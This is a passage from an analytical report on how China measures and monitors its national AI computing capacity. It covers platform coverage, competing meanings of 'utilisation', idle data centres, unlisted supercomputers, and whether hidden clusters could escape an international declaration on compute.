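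Other reports still put the share at over 60 percent. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* takes this figure from a state television report of 9 August, and People's Daily repeated it on 12 September. The figure fits the end-June total of 2,185 EFLOPS but is slightly too high for the end of July.

The drop may be a harmless result of delay. A new data centre may enter the total when it opens but take months to connect to the platform, so coverage would fall whenever construction speeds up. The location of the new sites does not explain the drop. The eight hubs and three newer zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply held more than 85 percent of national capacity at the end of July, or at least 2,080 EFLOPS. Even if every monitored machine were in one of these places, about 630 EFLOPS would still be unmonitored in regions the planners themselves chose.

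Schedulable capacity is much smaller, at 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That was equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, spread over an unknown number of sites. It has probably grown since. More than 20 organisations that schedule computing joined the NDA's platform in August 2026, and the 100,000-card Sugon 8000 has connected to the national scheduling system, according to a Sugon executive quoted by People's Daily. But the August announcements did not update the 110 EFLOPS figure.

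Beijing can currently observe much more computing capacity than it can assign, and the obstacles to scheduling are partly institutional. CAICT's 2026 analysis found that many constraints still limit scheduling between regions, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026). Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority and how participants should share the benefits.

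### The September 2026 claim

MIIT announced in September 2026 that China had achieved integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This sounds like full coverage, but two weeks earlier the NDA had reported coverage of less than 60 percent.

The two statements describe different platforms and probably different kinds of coverage. MIIT's claim concerns the China Computing Power Platform. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, based that claim on connections to platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions, and said the country could now inventory its computing capacity and monitor how it was running. Zhu (2025) reported in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* that the first ten regions had joined only in August 2025, so the expansion was quick. But a link to a province's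 platform gives Beijing data only on the data centres that already report to that province, and MIIT published no count of facilities or EFLOPS to show how many do.

Other official statements were more cautious. State television noted in its report of the announcement that MIIT's own five-year plan, published the same month, calls for deeper automated monitoring. Two weeks later, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) described the platform as "steadily connecting" the 31 regions. The 17 regional interconnection nodes had been approved by September, but not all of them were necessarily working.

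MIIT also pointed to billions of monitoring records and more than 10,000 registered business users, but neither number helps measure coverage. Hourly readings from 100,000 accelerators would produce 876 million records a year, so a platform could gather billions of records while monitoring only a small part of the national stock. The users are mostly people looking for computing time, and their number could grow even if no new data centres connected.

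The claim is believable if it means that every province now has a channel for sending data to Beijing, but that does not show that every large data centre uses the channel.

### What the platforms record

Officials would learn much less from a list of buildings than from a record of who is using each accelerator. Published documents on the national systems describe hardware and load, but do not specify whether the central government receives customers' names or descriptions of their computing jobs. The plan for the nodes requires "business information" from suppliers and applications, but does not list the fields.

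One city's platform shows how detailed such a record can be. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for a platform in the south-eastern city of Xiamen, lists the data that computing centres must send every day. They report each accelerator's brand, model, rated speed, server and resource pool. They also name every company that rents capacity, give its registration code and industry, and report its use of domestic and Nvidia chips separately. For each customer, they send hourly readings of processor, memory and network use.

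| | National interconnection nodes | NDA test platform | Xiamen's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owner, location, type and specification | Capacity by region | Model and rated speed of every card |
| Load | Required, but fields not listed | Workload and utilisation | Hourly, for each customer |
| Customer | Not specified | Not specified | Name, registration code and industry |
| Job | Not specified | Not specified | Application code in contract reports |

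Xiamen's daily reports would make a large training run hard to miss. A customer renting 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the European threshold in about a month, would show up as using about 10,000 PFLOPS, and its hourly readings would stay high for weeks. An official could work out that such a run was possible without knowing what the model was for. The readings would not prove that a run had happened, because serving a popular chatbot can also keep accelerators busy day and night. The contract report includes a code for the type of application, but the daily data do not identify individual jobs.

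The Xiamen system's hardware data also omits how servers are connected. It records which server and pool an accelerator belongs to, but ten thousand cards in one pool might not form a single cluster.

Xiamen's specification is not evidence of what other cities collect. It is also unclear how much of Xiamen's data reaches the province or Beijing. A province could send Beijing a daily total and keep the customer names, or the city could send only its own total and keep the rest.

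### Whether the record would support a declaration

An international declaration would need to describe the network inside each large site, which Xiamen's reports leave out, but it would not need hourly readings for every small customer. Even if China has several times as many large sites as the 52 that TechNode reported, officials could list them by hand. They could take owners and addresses from the MIIT register and ask each operator for the missing details about chips and networks.

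The register would also have been started for another purpose, to approve projects and sell computing time. A government that began counting its accelerators only after signing an agreement could choose which ones to count. If it had already used a register for years, it would have to alter many older entries to remove a site, and officials in several offices might have copies. This makes falsification harder, though not impossible, and it helps other countries only if they can see the older entries.

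The present gaps are large enough to matter for a declaration. The 1,000 EFLOPS outside the NDA's platform would be enough for 38 clusters of 26,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of a very large training run. Some of that capacity is no doubt in MIIT's register, and some may be monitored through a provincial platform. Without a published comparison of the lists, nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how much is missing from all of them.

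#### Late and selective reporting

Much of the record depends on what companies choose to report, and those with the most interesting clusters may be the least willing to report them. Data centre operators with idle machines want to join the platforms, which may bring them customers. A company that uses all its accelerators for its own models has no computing power to sell and may prefer to hide the size of its clusters from competitors. It has another reason to keep quiet if its Nvidia chips reached China in breach of American export controls.

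The problem could grow as private capacity grows. Guo Mingjun, an official at the State Information Center under the planning commission, expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, mostly from outside the government, according to HK01.

Even honestly reported entries go out of date quickly. AI capacity grew so fast in the year to September 2026 that a complete census taken at the start would have covered only about 41 percent of the stock at the end. If MIIT surveys companies once a year, the register alone cannot stay current, which is one reason the ministry wants automatic reporting.

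Automatic reporting reduces delay, but the state still has to trust the operator. In Xiamen, the computing centre's own software prepares, encrypts and digitally signs the daily report. The signature shows who sent the report and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the operator listed every card. To check that, an official would have to visit the site or compare the report with other evidence, such as the centre's energy approval and electricity bills. The state already holds much of this evidence, but the Xiamen specification contains no step for comparing it with the daily reports.

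## The view that the figures record construction more than usable capacity

Critics of the building boom argue that many of China's accelerators do very little work, and that the official totals therefore mostly measure how much hardware companies and local governments have bought. Even a complete list of accelerators would not show how much they are used. Some of the harshest criticism comes from Chinese state newspapers, which have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

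*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick in ChinaTalk, gives the fullest English-language version of the argument. It cites a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily about an AI computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. The site offered cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Less than half of the centre's racks held servers, the installed servers ran at under 30 percent utilisation, and the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If both figures for use are right, the centre used less than 15 percent of the computing it could have provided with every rack full.

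The same newspaper article reported nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Adding up announcements would therefore have given almost four times the number of working centres. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives similar figures, with more than 500 projects announced and at least 150 finished, though both counts may come from the same source.

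One bad centre proves little about the rest, but TMTPost has a broader estimate, which ChinaTalk translated. AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million, about a third. (A card-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, so 1.7 billion in half a year is about 390,000 accelerators.)

### Why officials and companies build ahead of demand

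A local government can announce a data centre's cost and capacity long before the centre has a customer. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, by Groenewegen-Lau, describes an industrial park in Zhongwei, Ningxia, where the city relocated farmers to make room. The park was meant to help raise the region's capacity from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025. Officials could meet a target like that with empty racks. MIIT's 2023 action plan also set its main target for 2025 in installed capacity, at more than 300 EFLOPS.

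Regions compete for this kind of success. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes idle data centres to competition between governments and to speculation. 廉 (2026) opens an article on Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, with the city's 125,000 PFLOPS and its first place in a national index of green computing, and reports that Hohhot now wants to become the "compute valley" of the world.

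Local governments also have a financial stake in data centres. Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, told the China Securities Journal in 2022 that eastern and western cities should divide the GDP and tax revenue from data centres between them. His proposal suggests that local governments care which of them gets the credit.

Companies have reasons to build early. A construction subsidy like Qianhai's pays a share of what a company invests, regardless of how many hours of computing it later rents out. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state and its firms to become the buyers, so they built without looking at real demand. Others speculated on hardware. MIT Technology Review (2025) interviewed Xiao Li, a property contractor who moved into data centres in 2023, when a single H100 could sell for up to 200,000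 yuan on the black market. A technical expert quoted by TMTPost complained that people from outside the industry had bought chips to hoard and "stuffed them into a random data center".

Some newer subsidies depend on use. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers, which pay out only when somebody rents a machine, and the Dezhou tender requires a minimum income from customers. In its November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, CAICT says that better management is reversing the tendency to favour construction over operation, but that centres led by local governments and state-owned firms have the greatest need to become more useful.

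All this explains why real machines would stand idle. It would make the official exaflop total wrong only if officials also reported unfinished capacity as working, and none of these accounts documents a case where they did.

### Cancelled projects and the central review

By 2025 the central government was treating the surplus as a problem. In July, Reuters reported that more than 100 data-centre projects had been cancelled in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023 (Malay Mail, 2025). Four sources put utilisation at around 20 to 30 percent.

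The NDRC had begun a nationwide assessment earlier that year. According to Reuters, the commission tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter said it also wanted to require a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum utilisation rate. The purchase agreement would be more useful, because it would oblige a developer to find a customer before building. A minimum utilisation rate would help only if the planners defined it well, and the source gave no details.

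The cancelled projects are weaker evidence against the official total than the closed ones, because a project that never opens installs no chips and should not be counted. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that some operators shut their facilities because rental income would not have covered electricity and maintenance. If MIIT still counts those sites, the total includes accelerators that nobody can currently use.

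### Why western sites struggled

Data centres in western China had many empty racks before the AI boom. China Electronics News (2022) reported in April that western sites had filled less than half of their racks, after six or seven years of construction in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Wang told the China Securities Journal that reducing these vacancies was one of the original purposes of East Data, West Computing.

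Distance has deterred some potential users. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometres and back, before network equipment adds delay. The programme aimed for a maximum of 20 milliseconds by 2025, and the project manager told Reuters that many remote facilities had missed the target. CAICT reported that November that connections between the hubs had basically met it. Both accounts can be right, since a data centre may have a poor connection to a well-connected hub.

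A delay of 20 milliseconds is not much of a problem for most AI work. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for generating images or video. Yet Irene and Nick report that Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, still found many eastern companies unwilling to move their computing west in March 2026. The difficulty of moving large datasets or getting help when a machine fails may deter them more than the delay.

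The electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers that data centres need are harder to find in the west. A 2021 industry report placed 87.5 percent of the country's data-centre talent in North, East and South China. This figure probably understates the talent available in Inner Mongolia, which Chinese statistics usually include in North China. Hohhot claims to have trained more than 20,000 people for the industry, though only some of them stayed.

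Many centres also have a mixture of chips. Developers must adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend, and in late 2024 Caijing judged domestic chips usable but not yet good to use. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, expects the planned national cloud service to solve this by letting customers state how much computing and network capacity they need without having to know which chips they are using. That could work for standard jobs, but someone would still have to adapt the software. Some western hubs have a more basic problem, according to Communications Weekly, because they still consist mainly of ordinary servers.

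Cheap electricity was supposed to make up for these drawbacks. The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can account for 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs leave out the building and the chips, which are by far the largest expenses of an AI centre. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years.

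The saving from moving west is therefore small. At the prices that the China Mobile manager gave CCTV, electricity costs about 58 percent less in Inner Mongolia than around Beijing or Shanghai. If electricity is 5 percent of the total cost at the eastern price, the owner saves about 3 percent overall. One idle month in three years wastes about as much, so a western centre that takes a few months longer to find customers loses its cost advantage.

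### Where the capacity is

Irene and Nick point to a provincial ranking that CAICT published in 2025. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of the ten are eastern, and only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are western. They see the real pattern as a move to the outskirts of rich cities, which they call "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute".

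Irene and Nick are right about the eastern concentration but go too far in calling the western part of the programme fake. According to MIIT's regional figures for June 2026, reported in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), the east had 55.9 percent of intelligent computing power, the west 32.6 percent, the centre 10.6 percent and the north-east 0.9 percent. The western share comes to about 710 EFLOPS and is somewhat larger than the west's share of the population, about 27 percent at the 2020 census. Irene and Nick suggest that the western data centres serve the inference needs of a sparsely populated region, but Inner Mongolia alone had 297 EFLOPS in May, far more than its 24 million or so people could need.

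The official "west" also includes Chengdu and Chongqing, two very large cities with many local customers, so the remote share of capacity must be below a third. If remoteness is the main cause of idleness, most of China's capacity should be in use.

### Four meanings of "utilisation"

MIIT's utilization figure appears to answer the critics. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that the ministry put the "overall utilization rate" of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 percent, more than double what the four Reuters sources had estimated a year earlier.

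Utilisation can mean at least four things. An imaginary AI centre might have 500 racks, 350 of which hold servers. With 16 cards in each filled rack, it would have 5,600 cards.

| Meaning | What happens at the centre in one month | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 350 of the 500 racks hold servers | 70% |
| Cards rented | Customers rent 2,800 of the 5,600 cards | 50% |
| Time busy | The rented cards run jobs 60 percent of the time, and the others never run | 30% |
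| Arithmetic achieved | Busy cards reach 40 percent of their rated speed | 12% |

The owner could truthfully advertise 70 percent utilisation while a critic reports 12 percent. If each card is rated at 320 trillion operations per second, the centre adds 1.8 EFLOPS to total rated capacity but does only about 0.2 EFLOPS of useful work on average.

An engineer at the same centre might quote 40 percent, meaning the achieved speed as a share of the rated speed. For training jobs, CAICT calls this measure model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) and considers 40 to 50 percent fairly good. MFU measures how efficiently a job uses the cards it runs on, so a centre with one efficient customer and thousands of idle cards can still report a high MFU.

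MIIT's 71.4 percent is a "racking rate" (上架率, *shangjia lü*), the term used in Chinese reports of the announcement, including 周 and 唐 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*. Xinhua's English service translated it as "utilization". The translation follows a common Chinese usage, as the Beijing city government's glossary defines data-centre utilisation as racks in use divided by total racks and gives *shangjia lü* as another name for it. The reports of MIIT's announcement include no formula from the ministry and no figures for cards rented, time the cards were busy or arithmetic achieved.

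The 71.4 percent rate also covers computing facilities of every kind, including racks of ordinary web servers. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the rate applied to those racks, about 3.9 million were empty. Empty racks contain no accelerators, so they should not add to the exaflop total.

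The low figures are just as hard to interpret. TMTPost's figure of one-third is a share of card-hours, but it could refer to the hours when customers were renting the cards or the hours when the cards were running jobs. Reuters did not say which kind of utilisation its sources meant. TechRadar took the claim that up to 80 percent of new capacity was idle from MIT Technology Review, which took it from local Chinese publications.

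Critics also cite a utilisation rate of less than 5 percent, which The Star's *Tech war* (2024) attributes to the State Information Center. That figure covers the central processors of privately held servers, which many companies leave idle most of the time as a reserve for busy periods. It does not show how heavily AI accelerators are used.

71.4 percent of racks could be full while customers used only 30 percent of the available card-hours, so MIIT's figure and the critics' estimates could both be correct.

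### Whether demand has caught up

Racks seem to be filling. TMTPost put average rack occupancy at under 60 percent in late 2024. The July 2026 figure is more than 11 percentage points higher, though the two averages may not cover similar facilities. 聯合新聞網 reported that CAICT's 2026 analysis found strong demand across the country, but that only seven provinces had filled more than 75 percent of their racks.

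Some individual centres are reportedly busy. The local manager of Yisuan, a company in the remote western hub of Qingyang, told the news site Huanqiu that its 10,000-card cluster there has run at nearly 80 percent utilisation since 2024. Its customers include the photo-editing company Meitu. CAICT reports utilisation of over 80 percent at a centre in Ningbo, on the east coast, and says that one in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, passed 80 percent within three months of opening. Operators like to publicise such figures, and none of the three has a stated definition. The Qingyang cluster does show that a remote site can attract paying customers from other parts of the country.

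The best evidence of higher demand is the number of tokens, the fragments of text or other data that AI models process. China's statistics bureau put average daily use at several hundred trillion in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By a rough estimate, models of that size would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day to process 300 trillion tokens, an average of about 260 EFLOPS. If the accelerators achieve 20 percent of their rated speed, this work needs about 1,300 EFLOPS of rated capacity, roughly 60 percent of the June 2026 total.

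That estimate could easily be several times too high, because many tokens go through smaller models and services save work by reusing results for repeated text. Even a fifth of it would have occupied a third of China's total AI capacity in June 2025. The 2024 surplus arose when many companies gave up training their own models and few people were yet using the finished ones. Technology companies told Caijing at the time that they expected this gap in demand to last until about mid-2025, and judging by the token figures, they were roughly right.

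The same Global Times article cites a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that AI capacity will grow by 50.3 percent a year until 2030, up from their earlier forecast of 46.2 percent. The forecast is weaker support because it covers how much hardware China will have rather than how much of it will be used, and because Inspur makes its money selling the hardware.

Most of the evidence for idle accelerators is now old. CAICT put the stock at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, shortly before the Reuters report, and at 2,185 EFLOPS a year later. Measured by rated speed, nearly two-thirds of the accelerators in the newer total therefore arrived after the critics made their estimates. These could be much busier than the earlier ones, particularly if large technology companies bought them for their own services. Some could also belong to another round of local projects without customers.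 MIIT could show how heavily the accelerators are used by publishing card-hours offered and used.

Low utilisation would not be good news for a foreign government worried about undeclared training runs, because the owner of an idle accelerator can start using it without buying anything or turning customers away. A large run, however, would need many idle accelerators on one fast network.

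## The view that the programmes leave room for hidden capacity

Some foreign observers suspect that China has large AI clusters that appear in no public record. Such a cluster might still be in the industry ministry's (MIIT's) register, in which case the government could declare it whenever it chose. If it were missing from the register too, even officials who wanted to declare everything would leave it out. Most of the published evidence concerns clusters that foreigners cannot see, and reveals little about what the ministry knows.

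### China's withdrawal from the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Owners enter voluntarily by running Linpack, a standard test in 64-bit arithmetic, and submitting the result. In November 2019, China had 227 machines on the list, against 118 for the United States, and China's machines provided 31.9 percent of the list's combined speed, according to TOP500 (2019). By June 2025 China had 46, and TOP500 noted that it had added no new machines for the second list running. In November 2026 it had 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). A country that stops adding machines loses places as faster ones displace its old ones, so its count can fall even if owners withdraw nothing.

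*China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (Tom's Hardware) dates the change to about 2021, after Washington blacklisted the supercomputer maker Sugon and a centre in Wuxi. *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, 2026) dates it to 2023. Perhaps the fastest machines disappeared from the list first and the ordinary ones later. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, has said Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. According to Ling, he told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that three Chinese exascale machines, capable of at least 1 EFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, might already be running. He speculated that first place on the list could provoke more American restrictions.

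There is good evidence for at least two large unlisted machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, because scientists used them for work they entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. Their speed is less certain. In 2021, the Asian Technology Information Program estimated 1.05 EFLOPS for OceanLight and 1.3 EFLOPS for Tianhe-3. Tom's Hardware doubted these figures in *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* because OceanLight had reached only 1.2 EFLOPS in a simulation that used easier 32-bit arithmetic. This objection is weak because scientific programs usually run well below a machine's Linpack speed.

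China's own ranking was not much more informative. The 2024 list of the country's 100 fastest machines had no new systems and no exascale ones, and it identified the owners of four of the top five only as "server provider", according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. The same article repeats a longer, unconfirmed count from Dongarra of at least three machines of 1.3 to 1.7 EFLOPS and another of 2 EFLOPS. If all four exist and run about ten times faster in the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, as the American machine El Capitan does, they would provide roughly 70 EFLOPS, less than 3 percent of the official AI total for September 2026.

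Even one such machine could matter, though. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen submitted LineShine to the TOP500 list for the first time, and it ranked first with 2.198 EFLOPS. LineShine uses only ordinary processors, without accelerators, so it gains less than its rivals from lower precision. It still reached 7.92 EFLOPS on a mixed-precision test that resembles AI work more closely, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At that speed it would complete 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in about 15 days. Training would be slower than the test, and developers would have to adapt their software to an unusual processor, but at a fifth of the speed the run would take only about ten weeks.

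LineShine's entry partly reversed the withdrawal. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that the machine's speed did not surprise him but the decision to submit it did. According to Tom's Hardware, LineShine was reportedly built without public money, and it uses no Western parts that Washington could cut off. Owners of machines with foreign chips would have more to lose by submitting them. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that China had reported no other big system.

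Staying off the list is also common in the United States. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuses to take part, and most of the big cloud companies don't submit either. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies did. But the American government does list El Capitan, which it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. China is therefore unusual in being secretive about its national supercomputers, though not in having companies that stay silent about their AI clusters.

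State research centres built several of the unlisted supercomputers, and the ministry may have all of them in its records. This evidence therefore does not show that Beijing has lost track of any machine.

### The "dark compute" claim

The most dramatic figure for hidden capacity comes from dividing China's official AI total, which MIIT announced as 1,882 EFLOPS in April 2026, by the computing power of the Chinese machines in the TOP500. A South China Morning Post article, republished by The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, put the ratio at more than 6,000. The article did not name the experts behind its "dark pool" speculation.

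Dividing 1,882 EFLOPS by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS, which must be roughly the combined speed of the Chinese machines then on the list. The two EFLOPS figures measure very different things.

| | Official AI total | Chinese machines in the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | National total | Machines whose owners submitted results |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 64-bit |
| Speed | Manufacturer's rating | Measured in a test |
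| Amount | 1,882 EFLOPS | About 0.3 EFLOPS |

The article warns that the figures are "not directly comparable", but the headline compares them anyway.

LineShine's entry shows that the ratio of the official AI total to China's listed speed means little. The ratio fell from more than 6,000 to less than 1,000 in June 2026 because one supercomputer centre submitted a test result. That result raised the listed speed to at least 2.198 EFLOPS, when the official AI total was 2,185 EFLOPS.

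The same calculation would show "dark compute" worldwide. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is nearly 15,000 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, while all 500 machines on the November 2026 list add up to 19.57 EFLOPS in 64-bit. By this calculation, the world has about 750 times as much computing power as the ranking shows. Five American companies held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

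The South China Morning Post article also gives a smaller figure of 120 to 230 EFLOPS, which is the official total adjusted to the TOP500's standard. It doesn't say who made the adjustment or how. The range implies dividing the total by about 8 to 16, which would fit some machines but not others. El Capitan runs 9.6 times faster in mixed precision, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), but LineShine runs only 3.6 times faster and a Japanese machine with newer Nvidia chips runs 24.4 times faster.

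Even 24 would be too low for many chips in China. Nvidia rates the H20, an accelerator it designed for the Chinese market, at about 148 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1 trillion in 64-bit. If the national stock contains many chips like this, its 64-bit capacity could be far below 120 EFLOPS. The adjustment also doesn't correct for the difference in coverage, so it still compares the capacity of a whole country with that of a few volunteers.

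The ministry published the 1,882 EFLOPS figure, so the Chinese government has counted the accelerators behind it, though foreigners may not know where they are. Any capacity hidden from the state would be additional to that total, and the ratio gives no information about it.

### Totals without a list of sites

A stronger argument is that outsiders cannot match the national totals to actual places. According to Global Times, the National Data Administration's report for 2025 counted 42 large AI clusters, but the article does not list them. Interfax reports that there were 52 of the largest sites at the end of September 2026, but does not list them either. TechNode gave the same count for June, and national AI capacity grew by almost a fifth between the two dates, so the September count may have been out of date. Company announcements identify some of the largest sites, such as the one in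 Pinghu, but an outsider could not tell if the true total were 55. Chinese secrecy law also limits how far researchers can go to find out.

The United States publishes even less of this information. According to The Star, it has no single national figure for AI computing power because private companies own most of the capacity and measure it in different ways. Outside estimates put the American share at roughly 50 to 75 percent of the world's capacity, a wide range for the country with the most capacity. A missing site list is therefore normal and is not by itself a sign that a government is hiding anything.

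#### An outside search for the sites

The intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in technology, tried to compile such a list in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). They searched for facilities that Chinese sources called intelligent computing centres or supercomputing centres and described as doing machine learning or similar work. Each had to have a Chinese owner and a public announcement from before March 2025. The researchers found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced, and recorded the address, capacity and owners of each where they could.

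Strider and SCSP's headline figure is more than 750 EFLOPS. About 350 EFLOPS of this belonged to operating centres and 395 to announced ones, so more than half did not exist yet. Even the 350 may include unbuilt capacity, because they classed any partly finished centre as operating and counted its maximum planned size. They call the total "long-term potential", which many of the centres would take five to ten years to reach. They usually could not tell whether a centre's capacity was stated in FP16 or FP32. They give the number of centres with a known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, while their separate counts for operating and announced centres add up to 168.

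Strider and SCSP compare the 750 EFLOPS with a government target of 105 EFLOPS of AI capacity for 2025. MIIT put actual AI capacity much higher than the target, at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. The sevenfold gap between the 750 EFLOPS and the target therefore doesn't show that China built more than it admitted. MIIT's figure is also more than twice what the researchers found in operation, so they had located less capacity than the government claimed.

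That leaves about 440 EFLOPS that the ministry counted and the researchers could not account for, equivalent to about 440,000 H100s if both figures are in FP16. Much of it has ordinary explanations. Twelve of the operating centres had no capacity figure, and companies installed more accelerators between the search and the end of June. A search for two labels would also miss any site that its owner simply calls a data centre, as Alibaba or Tencent might. Some of the remainder could be at unannounced sites, but the study provides no way to separate that capacity from the rest.

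Chinese companies could also put capacity abroad. Two of the 207 centres are outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines. Strider and SCSP suggest that foreign sites could help Chinese data centres get around American export controls or serve Chinese forces overseas. It is unclear whether MIIT's total covers such sites. Two publicly announced centres are very little evidence that anyone is hiding capacity abroad.

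### What military ties show

Strider and SCSP also identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers of the centres, then added their direct parent companies to reach 856 organisations. Of these, 88, or about 10 percent, had documented ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defence industry, or bodies under American sanctions or other restrictions. Fifty-nine had ties to the military, 53 to the defence industry and 29 to restricted bodies, with some counted in more than one group.

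A tie can be weak under these definitions. Registration as a PLA supplier is enough, whatever the company sells. Being a customer of a restricted body also counts, which could in principle include every centre that buys Huawei's chips, since Huawei is on an American blacklist. The count of 29 suggests that Strider used a narrower test or lacked the purchase records. The 856 also include 602 parent companies, whose defence business may be unrelated to their data centres.

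Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it benefits if companies follow the study's advice to track Chinese activity in close to real time. The figure of 88 could still be correct, but it is difficult for others to check because much of the data is proprietary and readers have to write to the company for the sources.

The individual cases are more informative than the total. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned firms set up with Huawei, promotes "smart military" services, including drone development and the analysis of images for combat. Advertising such services is much closer to military use than a parent company's name on a supplier register, but Strider and SCSP describe no particular military job that ran at the center.

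Highlander, a partner in an underwater computing centre off Hainan, has been under American sanctions since 2022, and another partner, Sinnet, is a registered PLA supplier. The centre reportedly runs chat assistants based on DeepSeek's models. Despite its close links to the military, it is too small for the biggest training runs. Its capacity is 2,000 PFLOPS, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents in FP16, and at 40 percent of its rated speed it would need nearly five months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

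The model developer Zhipu is a registered PLA supplier and appears in the army's procurement records, though Strider and SCSP found no direct evidence that the military uses its models. Zhipu is also a customer of the large Pinghu data centre. If the PLA secretly paid Zhipu to train a large model there, anyone watching the site would know about the hardware but could mistake the job for ordinary commercial work. Under an agreement with a size threshold, China would have to report the run whoever had ordered it, so inspectors would need evidence of the run more than the client's name.

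A cluster that the army built and ran for itself would be a bigger problem for a declaration. It would not need vouchers or commercial customers, and it is unclear whether military data centres enter MIIT's register. Strider and SCSP think that purely military products are probably missing from the cyberspace regulator's public lists of approved AI services, and the same could be true of military hardware. The civilian building boom would give such a project some cover, because an order for 20,000 Huawei accelerators attracts little attention when China Mobile is buying more than that in a single tender round. Strider and SCSP do not document any such cluster.

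## What the official exaflop figures count

Showing that a cluster is missing from the official total requires knowing which machines the total is supposed to include. CAICT, the research academy of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), explained in some detail how it made the early estimates of China's computing power. But MIIT does not appear to have published a method for the AI total it now announces every quarter, so outsiders have to infer from the figures which machines it counts.

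### CAICT's shipment method

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) gives a total of 135 EFLOPS for 2020. The researchers calculated nearly all of it from sales. For each of the last six years, they multiplied the number of servers that manufacturers shipped in China by the average speed of a server in that year, then added the six results:

capacity = sum over six years of (units shipped × average speed per unit)

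They used six years because servers normally stay in service for about that long under asset-allocation standards. They applied the same formula to accelerator shipments for the AI part and relied mainly on the TOP500 and its Chinese counterpart for supercomputers. The result was 77 EFLOPS of general-purpose capacity, 56 of intelligent (AI) capacity and 2 of supercomputing capacity, all measured in FP32 or converted to it.

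The formula counts a machine as working from the year of its sale until the sixth year. It therefore counts an accelerator in a warehouse the same as one in a data centre, and it leaves out older accelerators that still run. The age limit made little difference to the AI figures because sales were growing so fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 500,000 AI servers in the six years to 2021, including 230,000 in 2021, according to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022).

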